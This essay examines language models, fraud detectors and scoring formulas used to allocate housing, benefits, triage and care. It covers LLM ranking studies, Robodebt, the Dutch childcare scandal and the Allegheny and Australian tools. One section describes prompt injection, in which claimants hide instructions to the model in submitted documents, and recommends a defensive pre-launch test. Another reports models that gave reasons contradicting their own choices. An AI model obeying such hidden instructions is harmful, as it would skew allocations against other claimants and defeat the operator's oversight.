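Hospitals can game the six heart statuses, but anyone can read the rules and see which status a patient on a balloon pump gets. A general language model has no comparable rules to read. The operator writes a prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language, and adds a claimant's answers, letters or case notes. The model then gives a score or picks one of two claimants. The prompt sets part of the objective, and the rest comes from the model's training, which the operator usually neither chose nor saw.

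The model also uses free text as evidence, and it may score a vivid letter above a dull one that reports the same facts. The operator has to test for this because reading the prompt will not reveal it.

### Ranking homeless households in St. Louis

In 2025 Pokharel and colleagues ran a test close to real use, with questionnaires from 1,584 households that had sought homelessness services in St. Louis between 2021 and 2024. To keep the records private, they used two small models that run on local computers, Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-7B.

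Language models are unreliable at ranking a long list all at once, so the researchers presented two households at a time and asked which should get transitional housing. They covered about 40% of all possible pairs and combined the answers with a method called rank centrality. In this method, an imaginary walker moves at random between households, each time to one that won a comparison with the last, and the households where the walker spends the most time rank highest.

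The researchers ran the whole procedure twice for each model. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means identical rankings, 0 means unrelated and −1 means reversed.

| Group | Llama, between runs | DeepSeek, between runs | Llama and VI-SPDAT | DeepSeek and VI-SPDAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 325 single adults | 0.25 | 0.48 | −0.18 and −0.19 | 0.12 and 0.07 |
| 698 families | 0.13 | 0.28 | −0.07 and −0.20 | 0.22 and 0.17 |
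| 561 young people | 0.20 | 0.03 | −0.15 and −0.16 | 0.06 and 0.04 |

DeepSeek's rankings of young people were almost unrelated across two runs that differed only by chance. The answers that best explained a ranking also changed from run to run, and often included blank ones. Agreement with a second vulnerability score used in St. Louis was no better, at −0.03 to 0.16.

In pairs of households where caseworkers had assigned intensive help to only one, the models ranked that household higher 51–62% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. The VI-SPDAT did so 69% of the time for single adults but was also close to chance for families and young people. Vacancies also affected who got help, so no ranking could have predicted these decisions very well.

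The study doesn't report a rank correlation between the two models, but a separate test shows how much models can differ. The researchers gave the ten pairs of households from Kube and colleagues' experiment to eight models, most of them much larger than those two. When the prompt contained only predicted risks, with no indication of which kind of household the operator wanted to favour, seven models favoured the household with better prospects, and GPT-3.5 nearly always favoured the one at greater risk.

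The ranking prompt had the same gap, so Llama's negative correlations with the VI-SPDAT may partly reflect a different goal. The VI-SPDAT is also a flawed proxy, but neither point explains why a model's own answers conflicted.

### What a better prompt changed

In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) tested a new prompt on the same records. The prompt defined vulnerability, restricted the model to the information provided, allowed ties and asked for a short reason. They also kept the model's randomness low. Llama-3-8B, the same model as before, now put 94–96% of pairs in the same order in both runs. Several things differed between the two studies, so it is unclear which change helped. But an operator that gets a poor result should suspect its prompt as well as the model.

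The new definition shows how easily a prompt can drift from a written objective. Under it, a household counts as more vulnerable if it seems more likely to need services again within two years, "conditional on receiving homeless assistance now". But urgency depends on how a household would fare without the good being allocated. If "assistance" includes the scarce flat, the households that would fare worst with a flat would rank highest, so a household could come first because a flat would help it little.

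The researchers also counted circles, in which a model puts A above B, B above C and C above A. Random choices would produce a circle in a quarter of all groups of three. Llama produced one in about 2–3% of groups, and a third small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in 4–5% on most of the datasets. Yet Qwen's rankings were the most consistent between runs, so a ranking can be stable even when some of the comparisons behind it contradict each other.

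This suggests a small first test. The operator picks about 30 varied cases and has the model compare every pair, which takes 435 comparisons for 30 cases. If the results contain many circles, in which A ranks above B, B above C, and C above A, more comparisons will not help, and the prompt or model has to change. If there are few circles but the rankings still differ between runs, more comparisons should steady them.

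Stable rankings can still be wrong, and Pokharel and colleagues warn that neither measure can detect a model whose bias is perfectly consistent. The models also occasionally chose one household and then gave a reason for choosing the other, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of how a model reached its answer.

### Stated goals, ties and newer models

Writing a goal into the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) asked models and people to divide goods fairly. In one problem, about a third of people chose the perfectly equal division, while GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts and three other models never did. But GPT-4o picked the equal division more than 80% of the time when it was given a list of five possible divisions. When told to care about equal outcomes, GPT-4o produced them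 in only about 17% of its answers, and the other models did worse.

Models also tend to pick a winner where people see a tie. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), people and models could choose between two patients or toss a coin, and people chose the coin far more often. In the housing example, 30 households with need 6 may be competing for five flats. A model that always picks winners would hide the tie and replace a fair lottery with an arbitrary choice.

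Further training on people's decisions helped only partly. Training on 3,960 kidney decisions raised the best model's accuracy at predicting people's choices from 58% to 77%, but a simple decision tree that used the same data reached 78%. When the training data included coin tosses, most of the models' tosses came in cases where the person had made a choice.

Newer models do not clearly match people better. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and models whether a share of pirate treasure was acceptable. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, gave the same answer as the matched person 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller and older model, did so 67% of the time. People disagreed among themselves, so a perfect score was impossible. The task concerned what the goods were worth to each pirate, not who needed them. An operator can learn little from this study,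 or from the small models in the St. Louis tests, about how well a current model would rank households, so it has to test the exact model it plans to use.

### Changing only a patient's sex and name

Emergency departments sort patients into five levels of urgency. In *EQUITRIAGE*, Young and Matthews (2026) made 9,346 pairs of cases from real hospital records. Each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs and medication, but a different sex and first name. Before testing, the researchers decided that a model would count as sensitive to gender if it gave the two cases different urgency levels in more than 5% of pairs. The table shows how often the levels differed under three prompts.

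| Model | Standard prompt | Told to ignore demographics | Name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 38.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.3% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 34.3% | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 48.9% | 63.5% |

All five models failed under the standard prompt, but for different reasons. Removing the name, age and sex should leave two identical texts, so the last column mostly measures randomness. Nearly all of Gemini's changes therefore came from the patient's sex or name, and when the researchers repeated 500 identical cases with it, only 0.4% changed. Nemotron gave different answers to what should have been the same text more than half the time, which makes it unfit for the job regardless of any gender bias.

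DeepSeek's decisions changed no more often than its randomness would explain, but the direction of the changes revealed a bias. It rated the female version less urgent about twice as often as the male version, and this imbalance disappeared when the details were removed. An operator that counted only how many decisions changed would have missed the bias.

Telling models to ignore demographics more than doubled the changes in two models. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced agreement with nurses in all five. Both are common prompting advice, so an operator should test each separately. Removing a name still leaves other cues in the text. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) reports that incidental details often changed the severity models assigned, in some cases regardless of whether the text stated the detail positively or negatively.

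### When claimants use AI too

Developers are building software that acts for claimants. *BABA-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on tasks such as helping a 54-year-old man who runs short of food each month. The agent has to check whether he qualifies for food benefits, find a pantry that serves his town and ask about delivered meals. Such agents could help people like those who gave up on disability claims when US offices closed, so banning AI-written applications would probably exclude some people in real need.

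A detailed, moving letter used to take effort or a skilled helper, but now anyone can produce one in seconds. Good writing never proved need, and it is now even weaker evidence of it. Pokharel and colleagues cite studies in which language models favoured longer answers, answers in a certain position, and text they had generated. These studies did not use benefit applications, so how large these effects would be there is uncertain. If models also favour their own text in applications, a claimant could gain by using the same model as the operator, without stating anything false.

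A submitted document can also contain instructions to the model, perhaps in type that a human reader would not notice. This is called prompt injection, and it can work because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the claimant's documents as one stream of text and may not keep them apart. The operator should give the model only text that a human reader would also see, and should have staff examine any document that seems to address the model. Finding such text does not prove fraud, because it may have come from a pasted template or a helper without the claimant's knowledge.

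### A test to pass before launch

These steps combine the checks from the studies above:

1. Write down the cases, measures and pass marks before running anything.
2. Submit identical cases at least five times, to measure how often decisions change by chance.
3. Swap the order of the households and of the facts about them. Reword letters without changing the facts, using short, long, plain and AI-written versions.
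4. Change only traits that should not matter, such as name, sex or ethnicity. Compare the number of changed decisions with the number that change by chance, and check whether one group loses more often.
5. Change one fact that should matter, such as the date of an eviction. Without this step, a model that gave everyone the same score would look perfectly stable.
6. Add harmless hidden instructions to some test documents and check that no score moves.
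7. Compare the scores with assessors' estimates of need, as with any other proxy, and put a simple points formula through the same comparison.

A model can meet the same total need on every run while housing different households. Suppose there are 20 flats, the 20 neediest households each have need 9, and each run misses four of them at random and houses four households with need 6 instead. Every run then meets 16 × 9 + 4 × 6 = 168 points of need, close to the maximum of 180. Yet about six of the 20 neediest households get different results between any two runs (20 × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 6.4). A pass mark should therefore also limit how many households gain or lose a flat when the operator repeats the run.

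The number of test cases also matters. If none of 60 pairs changes, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 5%. With 300 unchanged pairs, that upper limit falls to about 1%.

### Deciding or only extracting facts

An operator can let the model decide who has priority, or use it only to extract facts for a fixed scoring rule. In the second design, the model reads a family's letter and fills in fields such as the eviction date and the number of people per room, quoting the sentence that supports each entry, and ordinary code then adds up the points.

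Language models are a poor substitute for that code. *Ethical AI on the Waitlist* (Murray, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gave three models a simple rule for matching kidneys to patients. The rule required compatible blood types, a height difference of less than 12.5 cm and a weight difference of less than 15 kg. On real transplant records, the models applied it correctly in 80–88% of trials. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never approved an incompatible pair but rejected half of the compatible ones. Without the rule, the models were right in 69–78% of trials. Current models would probably do better, but a few lines of code would make no mistakes and give the same answer every time.

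When Murray and colleagues asked the models to rank 15 compatible patients, the rankings also varied between trials. A patient's place typically moved by about three ranks with GPT-4o and by one or one and a half with the other two models.

Extracting facts keeps the objective in a readable formula and gives claimants something specific to dispute. A family can point out that its eviction is in March, not May, but would struggle to dispute an unexplained need score of 7 out of 10. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a similar check on decisions about food benefits in California. The framework extracts the facts and the agency's explanation from the records of disputed cases and compares them with eligibility rules written as code.

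This design still needs the tests above. If a rule uses ten facts and the model gets each right 98% of the time, independently of the others, about 18% of files will contain at least one error. A hidden instruction could also falsify a field, although requiring a quotation makes this easier to catch. And the model might miss hardship more often in letters from people who write badly.

The fixed rule also leaves out any need that the form doesn't ask about. For example, the form may ask only about overcrowding, but a mother may write that her son's dialysis machine does not fit in their room. The model can flag such a sentence for a caseworker without scoring it. If the same kind of need keeps appearing, the operator can add it to the written rule and publish how many points it is worth.

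## Keeping fraud control and budget limits from replacing need

A welfare agency can publish a good rule for assessing need and still end up pursuing other goals. Ministers ask for savings, managers set targets for recovered money, and the agency starts using software it bought to help judge claims to find claims to reject. This value drift often starts with fraud detection, where a tool that sounds accurate can be wrong about most of the people it flags.

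### Why most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose 100,000 people claim a benefit and 2% of the claims are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 fraudulent claims | 1,800 | 200 |
| 98,000 honest claims | 4,900 | 93,100 |

Of the 6,700 people flagged, 4,900 are innocent, which is 73%. Honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces more flags than all the fraud. If p is the share of claims that are fraudulent, d the share of those that the detector catches and f the share of honest claims it wrongly flags, the share of flagged people who are guilty is

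pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

or 27% here. For a flag to be right even half the time, f would have to fall from 5% to about 1.8%.

The detector is still useful. Staff would find about 134 frauds in 6,700 claims chosen at random, compared with 1,800 in the 6,700 flagged claims. A flag is therefore a good reason to review a claim, but not to stop paying it. If staff were as accurate as the detector and made unrelated mistakes, their review would uphold the flags on 1,620 guilty people and 245 innocent ones, reducing the innocent share to 13%. Most of that gain disappears if staff trust the flag or look at the same faulty record.

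Now suppose the agency skips the review and demands $1,000 from everyone it flagged. All the guilty people pay, and half of the innocent people pay because they cannot prove that they owe nothing. The agency collects $1.8 million from the guilty and $2.45 million from the innocent. If managers judge the project by money recovered, more than half of what they count as success is money taken from innocent people. A worse detector would score even higher, because doubling the rate of false flags would bring in another $2.45 million.

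### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance for part of their childcare costs in advance and settles the exact amount after the year ends. In 2013 it began using a model that gave each application a risk score, based on past applications that staff had judged correct or incorrect. Staff then reviewed the applications with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority found the use of this input unlawful and discriminatory. According to Amnesty International, the reviewers were not told why an application had scored highly.

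A wrong flag did so much damage because of the rule for recovering money. If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the cost, the authority could reclaim the entire year's allowance. Someone who had received €10,000 and was €200 short could owe the full €10,000. The authority believed that the law required this, and the country's highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. The authority also refused affordable payment plans to parents it considered deliberate or grossly negligent offenders. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have put some families through more reviews than others, but a small paperwork error would not have ruined them.

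The authority falsely accused tens of thousands of families of fraud, as Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* recounts. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee called the affair an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month.

Repairing the harm has taken longer than causing it. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026), a government progress letter to parliament, reports that officials have finished nearly all the full assessments of parents' cases. Payments for further damages are still under way, and NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken* reports a budget of close to €12 billion for the whole operation. The government wants to make every eligible victim an offer by the end of 2027. But the foundation that handles most of these claims closes about 300 a month and would need to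 close at least 675, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026). The bill may also grow. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti's parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (2026), cite a ruling published in November 2026 that holds the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent.

### Robodebt and the averaging error

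Australia's Robodebt scheme made no predictions at all. Between 2015 and 2019 the Department of Human Services used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits. People on benefits reported what they earned each fortnight, while the tax office held records of what employers had paid them over the year. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out how the scheme compared the two:

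1. It took a person's pay for the year from the tax records.
2. It divided this evenly among the fortnights.
3. Where the average was higher than the earnings the person had reported for a fortnight, it invited the person to prove that the report was right.
4. If the person did not, the department demanded repayment.

Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and spends the other half on benefits, correctly reporting zero earnings for each of those 13 fortnights. Her pay for the year is $13,000, so averaging assigns $500 to each of the 26 fortnights, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100, the scheme calculates an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in all. The department could add a 10% penalty, bringing the false debt to $2,860.

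Averaging would have done no harm in this case if the employer had given the exact dates of the job and the department had used them. It is also harmless for people who earn the same amount all year, but very few people who work while on benefits do. In government data described in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, fewer than 3% of people with earnings while on youth payments had a stable income over the year, and even among those on parenting payments the share was only 5–10%.

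The department had used averaging before, but only occasionally, and usually when the person agreed that it matched their real income. Its staff had also examined files and asked employers for details. Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* describes how Robodebt shifted the work of proof to recipients, some of whom had to account for earnings from five years earlier. The department had already reviewed about 20,000 files with discrepancies for each of those years, which had probably uncovered most of the overpayments. Robodebt extended the search to 866,857 possible cases over three years. The remaining cases were therefore less likely to involve a real debt, just as the department was reducing its checks.

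### How savings became the measure of success

Officials had plenty of warning. The department's own analysis in 2014 showed that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Lawyers in a second department, responsible for social security policy, advised that the method might not be lawful. Officials then removed any mention of averaging from the proposal, and the version that went to cabinet ministers promised "no change to how income is assessed". A pilot suggested that 60% of the planned interventions would lead to debts that were probably inaccurate.

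The scheme went ahead because it matched what the government wanted. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, found that senior officials measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. It described a strong drive for savings in a department whose purpose was to support people in need, and noted that welfare fraud was minuscule. Yet the stated purpose of the benefits had not changed, and ministers could describe the scheme as protecting the integrity of the system.

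The national ombudsman's investigation might have stopped it in 2017, but officials concealed the earlier legal advice from him. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found in 2026 that two of the six people referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officials who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and the other had misled the ombudsman.

The government stopped relying on averages alone in November 2019. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts. In June 2026 a court approved a further $475 million for about 125,000 claimants. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, so the scheme failed even to save money. Some people went hungry, and some died by suicide.

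The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations, several about automation. It asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. The framework would provide a clear route to review, explain in plain language how each system works, and give independent experts access to its rules and algorithms. The commission also proposed a body to audit such systems for fairness, bias and ease of use. Other recommendations would require agencies to document the assumptions behind promised savings and to pause recovery while someone disputes a debt, unless a law expressly allows otherwise.

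iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws* reports that the government accepted the recommendations, at least in principle, but it promised only to consider the new framework and audit body. Chaney (2026), in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat*, complains that there was still no framework by April 2026, even as the government introduced new automated tools in areas such as aged care. Chaney is a member of parliament who is campaigning for such a law, so she has reason to emphasise the delay.

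### Amsterdam's attempt to do it carefully

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a better test of whether a fraud detector can be fair, because the city tried hard to make it so. The software screened welfare applications and flagged those that investigators should examine more closely. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city consulted experts and people whom the software would affect, tested the model for bias and added technical safeguards. Few others had taken such care. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by Lighthouse Reports, states that Rotterdam had never tested whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and that the French social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

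Amsterdam revised the model after tests showed bias. The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that the city then tried the new version on live applications and found that some biases remained, including one against women. The Digital Speaker's *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a less reliable account, reports that the first model unfairly singled out migrants and men, while the later one unfairly singled out Dutch nationals and women. The city concluded that the system was still neither fair nor effective enough, and scrapped it.

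The reported correction was to reweight the data, giving some groups' past cases more influence in training and others' less. This can even out the errors in old records but still fail on new applicants, who may differ from the people in those records. Past investigations are also a doubtful label for fraud, because they reveal it only among people someone chose to investigate.

Even with perfect data, an operator would have to decide what fairness means. Suppose two groups of 10,000 people have fraud rates of 1% and 4%, and a detector catches 90% of fraud and wrongly flags 5% of honest people in each group. In the first group, 495 of the 585 people flagged are innocent, or 85%. In the second, 480 of 840 are, or 57%. Making those two shares equal would mean giving honest people a higher chance of a false flag in one group than in the other. For a need-based objective, giving honest people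 an equal chance seems the better choice, since they are the ones false flags harm.

Amsterdam lost years of work, but it found the problem in a limited pilot, before the system went into routine use. A pilot can protect claimants only if the operator is willing to stop. Robodebt's pilot also produced alarming results, but its managers went ahead.

### Fraud also takes from people in need

An agency that gave up on fraud control would also fail to serve need. Suppose each of the 100,000 claims in the example pays $10,000 a year. Fraud then costs $20 million, enough to support 2,000 more households. People in need bear that loss directly when the budget is fixed, and visible fraud can weaken public support for the benefit even when it is not.

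After the scandal, the Dutch government offered €30,000 to each parent it recognised as a victim, but its checks were loose. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) cites an investigation by the newspaper NRC, whose sources inside the process say that at least 20,000 parents received this money or more without being victims. Those payments would total at least €600 million. Senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the extra cases helped to delay payments to the real victims.

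An agency can stop fraud without cutting off everyone it flags. Suppose it reviews all 6,700 flagged claims at $500 each, keeps paying in the meantime, and stops only the 1,800 that are fraudulent. If the reviews are accurate, it spends $3.35 million and saves $18 million a year. Cutting off everyone at once would avoid the cost of the reviews but take $49 million a year from honest people. An agency can therefore get most of the benefit of fraud control by choosing which claims to review, and avoid most of the harm by continuing to pay until the review is done.

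The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing software for choosing which Universal Credit claims to review. Universal Credit is the country's main benefit for working-age people on low incomes. Like any proxy, the software needs a blind check on a random sample that includes claims it did not flag. Without such a sample, the department would learn how often a flag is wrong, but not how much fraud the software misses or how much better it does than picking claims at random.

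### South Africa's grant and the limits of a budget

In South Africa, the dispute is about people whom automated checks kept from getting a benefit at all. The government launched the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020 for people with no income and no other grant. It pays R370 a month (about $23), far below the amount the country's statistics agency considers enough to buy food. Wits University's *Governments shouldn't rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) says that regulations from April 2022 allowed only online applications and in many cases treated the results of automated checks as final.

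The system compared applications with government databases and looked for deposits in applicants' bank accounts. It could count any deposit as income, including a loan or money held for a relative. The programme had 16 million recipients at the start and 5.6 million in 2022, although the government put the target group at about 18.3 million. The eligibility rules also changed over this period, so wrong database matches may not explain the whole fall. But the government was able to cut the grant's budget by billions of rand.

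The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the regulations. In January 2025 the High Court found several of them unconstitutional, including those that authorised the bank and database checks. The government appealed to the Supreme Court of Appeal. Damons (2026) reports in *South Africa* that judges at the August 2026 hearing questioned whether people too poor to own a phone should have to apply online. The court reserved its judgment.

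Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*, reports the challengers' figures of a 33% error rate in the databases and a 99% rejection rate on appeal. If the first figure is anywhere near correct, the second is unlikely to mean that nearly all the original decisions were right. More likely, appeals did not bring in much new evidence. A loan that was counted as income will be counted that way again if the appeal relies on the same bank record.

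The government's strongest argument is the cost of expanding the grant. The Treasury warned that the expansion ordered by the High Court could cost up to R139 billion a year, and *Sassa SRD grant* (Nemakonde, 2026) quotes the finance minister's argument that the state "can't afford to do more". Paying R370 a month to all 18.3 million people would cost about R81 billion a year, so the Treasury's figure presumably assumes larger payments, more recipients, or both. Either sum is a large expense for a government, and South Africa's constitution allows the state to extend social assistance gradually.

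A tight budget does not justify faulty checks. Suppose a government can afford to pay only two-thirds of the people who qualify. If it openly lowers the income limit, it can exclude the third who are least poor. If it instead relies on a database that wrongly rejects one applicant in three, it saves about the same amount but excludes people at every level of poverty, including a third of the poorest. Lowering the limit still puts need first and lets voters debate the change, whereas the faulty database excludes people by mistake while the written rules still promise them support.

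Data can also change what an agency means by need. According to research on Peru's system for assessing household poverty, described in LSE's *How algorithms shape who the state sees*, such systems can change how a government defines a problem and who deserves help. In South Africa, once any deposit could count as income, a woman who borrowed money for food could look less needy to the state than one who had gone without food.

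### Rules that keep the objective in place

Each of these warning signs was visible before the damage was complete, and each has a matching rule.

| Warning sign | Design rule |
|---|---|
| Claimants have to disprove an inference from a database | The agency needs evidence about the exact period before it demands money, and does not treat silence as an admission |
| A small mistake can cost as much as a large fraud | The agency recovers only what it overpaid, in affordable instalments, and waits while the debt is in dispute |
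| Managers count the money recovered or the cases closed | They subtract money wrongly taken and also count underpayments that staff put right |
| The budget includes savings from a tool that nobody has tested | The agency publishes its assumptions and agrees beforehand which pilot results would stop the project |
| Spending falls because more people fail the checks | The government changes the income limit or the payment openly |

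An agency that bears the burden of proof can still ask new applicants for evidence. A new applicant knows her current income better than the agency does and can reasonably show recent payslips. It is less reasonable to ask her to prove what she earned five years ago, because she had no reason to keep those payslips and the agency can ask her employer. Some people also never see the letter asking for proof. Under Robodebt, the agency could use averaged income to calculate a debt when someone didn't reply, so people who had moved house or were too ill to respond were at particular risk.

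Targets need the most care, because staff will work towards whatever their managers count. In the example with demands for $1,000, the agency appeared to gain $4.25 million, but it rightly recovered only $1.8 million of that and took the other $2.45 million from innocent people. Subtracting the second amount from the first gives a loss of $650,000. To calculate this, the agency has to investigate a random sample of the debts that people paid without complaint, since someone who fears the agency may pay money she never owed.

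## Deciding who may overrule the score

A caseworker may see that a debt is false or a score is wrong but have no power to correct it. An override is a human decision that replaces the system's result in a single case, and the operator has to decide who can make one. Overrides can correct errors caused by facts the score doesn't capture, such as the dialysis machine not fitting in the family's room. They also allow favouritism, inconsistency between caseworkers, and pressure from whoever complains loudest.

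In the housing example, suppose the score picks 12 of the 20 neediest households and eight with need 6, which meets 156 points of need. Caseworkers then use overrides to replace four of those eight with households with need 9 that the score missed, which adds 12 points. They also give two flats to acquaintances with need 2 instead of two households with need 9, which loses 14 points. The total falls to 154, so the operator would have done slightly better with no overrides, even though four of the six were right. If the acquaintances had displaced households with need 6 instead, the total would have risen to 160.

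How freely staff should be able to overrule the score depends on how much they know that the score leaves out, and on what stops them from misusing that power. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania and the Australian government made opposite choices about this.

### Screening calls in Allegheny County

In 2016 Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool for its child-welfare hotline. Call workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. They can look up hundreds of pieces of data about the family, including criminal history and past contact with child welfare, but they can't use it all systematically on every call. The tool condenses the records into a score from 1 to 20. Investigators' time is the scarce good here, and a high score subjects a family to scrutiny it didn't ask for.

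The score estimates the chance that the agency will remove a child from home within two years. Removal is a proxy for harm, and it depends partly on the agency's decisions. A child whose injuries nobody reports won't be removed. A family that the agency already watches closely may be more likely to lose a child than another family that behaves the same way.

Workers could overrule most scores on their own judgement. For the highest scores, guidelines strongly encouraged an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

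A technical fault later tested how well this worked by causing the tool to display some wrong scores for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga and colleagues found that workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even if they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it. Besides the score, the workers had the allegation they had heard and records they could open themselves. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, so they weren't ignoring it.

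Overrides also narrowed the gap between the shares of Black and white children investigated. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) summarises a study in which Cheng and colleagues compared four years of workers' decisions with what the tool alone would have recommended. The gap would have been 20% under the tool alone, and workers reduced it to 9%. This suggests that removing workers' discretion would have made the disparity worse, though it doesn't prove that they protected children better.

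When the Associated Press reported these findings in 2022, county officials called them hypothetical because workers could always override the tool. The officials fairly described how the county used it, but they also in effect conceded that the safeguard was the workers rather than the score.

According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare*, the county gave screeners minimal information about how the tool worked, and they couldn't explain some of its behaviour and made a game of trying to learn more about it. Their aim also differed from the tool's. *Rethinking "Risk" in Algorithmic Systems Through A Computational Narrative Analysis* (2023) describes screeners as relying on what they understood of a family's circumstances rather than on risk calculated from administrative data. If a caller reports a fresh bruise on a child with a low score, the worker may accept the two-year forecast and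 still want someone to visit today. This kind of override corrects the choice of objective, so a more accurate forecast wouldn't make it unnecessary.

Critics doubted that the county should use such a score at all. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks argued that the score's data came largely from public services, so poor families left far more records than families who paid for help privately. The American Civil Liberties Union found in a 2021 survey that 26 states had considered using predictive analytics in child welfare. *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021), however, notes that the county commissioned an ethical analysis before launch and an independent evaluation afterwards, and that families and workers saw considerable benefit in some proposed uses of these tools.

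The best evidence on whether a score helps workers who are free to ignore it is a randomised trial of a similar tool in another county, reported in *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). Workers with access to the tool saw a score for each child in a report, with the highest one emphasised, and a chart of how often children at each score were removed from their homes within two years. Access to the tool reduced children's hospital visits for injuries and narrowed racial disparities. The gains apparently didn't come from investigating the highest-scoring families, which suggests that the score helped workers concentrate on what it left out. The trial supports using a score as advice, but didn't test making it binding.

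Most of these findings about Allegheny are out of date, because they cover the tool's first years and the county has since revised it. The county was still using the tool in 2023.

### How Australia turns answers into a care budget

Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool determines how much government-funded help an older person gets at home. An assessor visits or phones, works through a long set of questions and, where relevant, gives some of 11 clinically validated tests of things such as memory and mobility. For someone with complex needs this can take three hours. Talking points for officials in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *FOI 26-2690 documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) describe what the algorithm then considers:

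1. what the person can and can't do
2. how well the resulting needs are already being met
3. compounding factors, which make one person's care more complex than another's

A woman who can't wash herself but whose husband helps her every day is therefore in a different position from one who lives alone. The answers determine each person's funding class. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026) lists eight classes for ongoing care, each with a quarterly budget. A separate algorithm assigns a priority category, which affects how soon the funding arrives, so someone in the right class can still wait too long.

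Assessors can also write notes in their own words. If the husband is exhausted and about to give up, a note may be the only record of it. The notes help the assessor draw up a support plan, but the algorithm doesn't use them.

Early guidance had promised assessors an override, but the government removed it before the new system began on 1 November 2025. From then on, assessors could depart from the result only to recommend residential care or certain short-term programmes. An assessor who thought someone in class 3 belonged in class 4 had to accept class 3.

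A second official, the assessment delegate, formally makes the decision but can't change the class either. When the independent senator David Pocock asked at a Senate hearing what the delegate was for, the department replied that the delegate checks that the answers accurately represent the person, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. In this design, people are responsible for the facts from which the formula alone determines the class.

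### The case for a binding result

The department's main argument for the formula is consistency. Officials told the senators that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Assessors approved 20–25% of home care packages at the highest level in 2024–25, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Needs vary from place to place, but probably not by that much. A formula that treats similar cases alike is a gain for a need-based objective.

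The other argument is that funding is limited, so a generous assessor in one town leaves less for people elsewhere. Officials pointed to $4 billion that recipients of the old packages had left unspent. The minister for aged care, Sam Rae, described this sum as incorrectly allocated, according to Open Forum's *How computers decide who gets care*. Some of it probably was, but people may also leave money unspent because they can't find a care worker or are saving for a crisis.

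Consistency also doesn't make a result correct, because a formula that leaves out a relevant factor leaves it out for everyone. Motor neurone disease can take away a person's ability to move, speak and swallow within months. The tool repeatedly underestimated how urgent these cases were, and in June 2026 the government created a separate priority pathway for people with the disease. HelloCare (2026) reports that the minister was "not satisfied" with how the tool set priorities and ordered a review. The pathway helps people with one well-known diagnosis, but a patient with a rare condition that progresses just as fast still needs someone who can notice the urgency and overrule the score.

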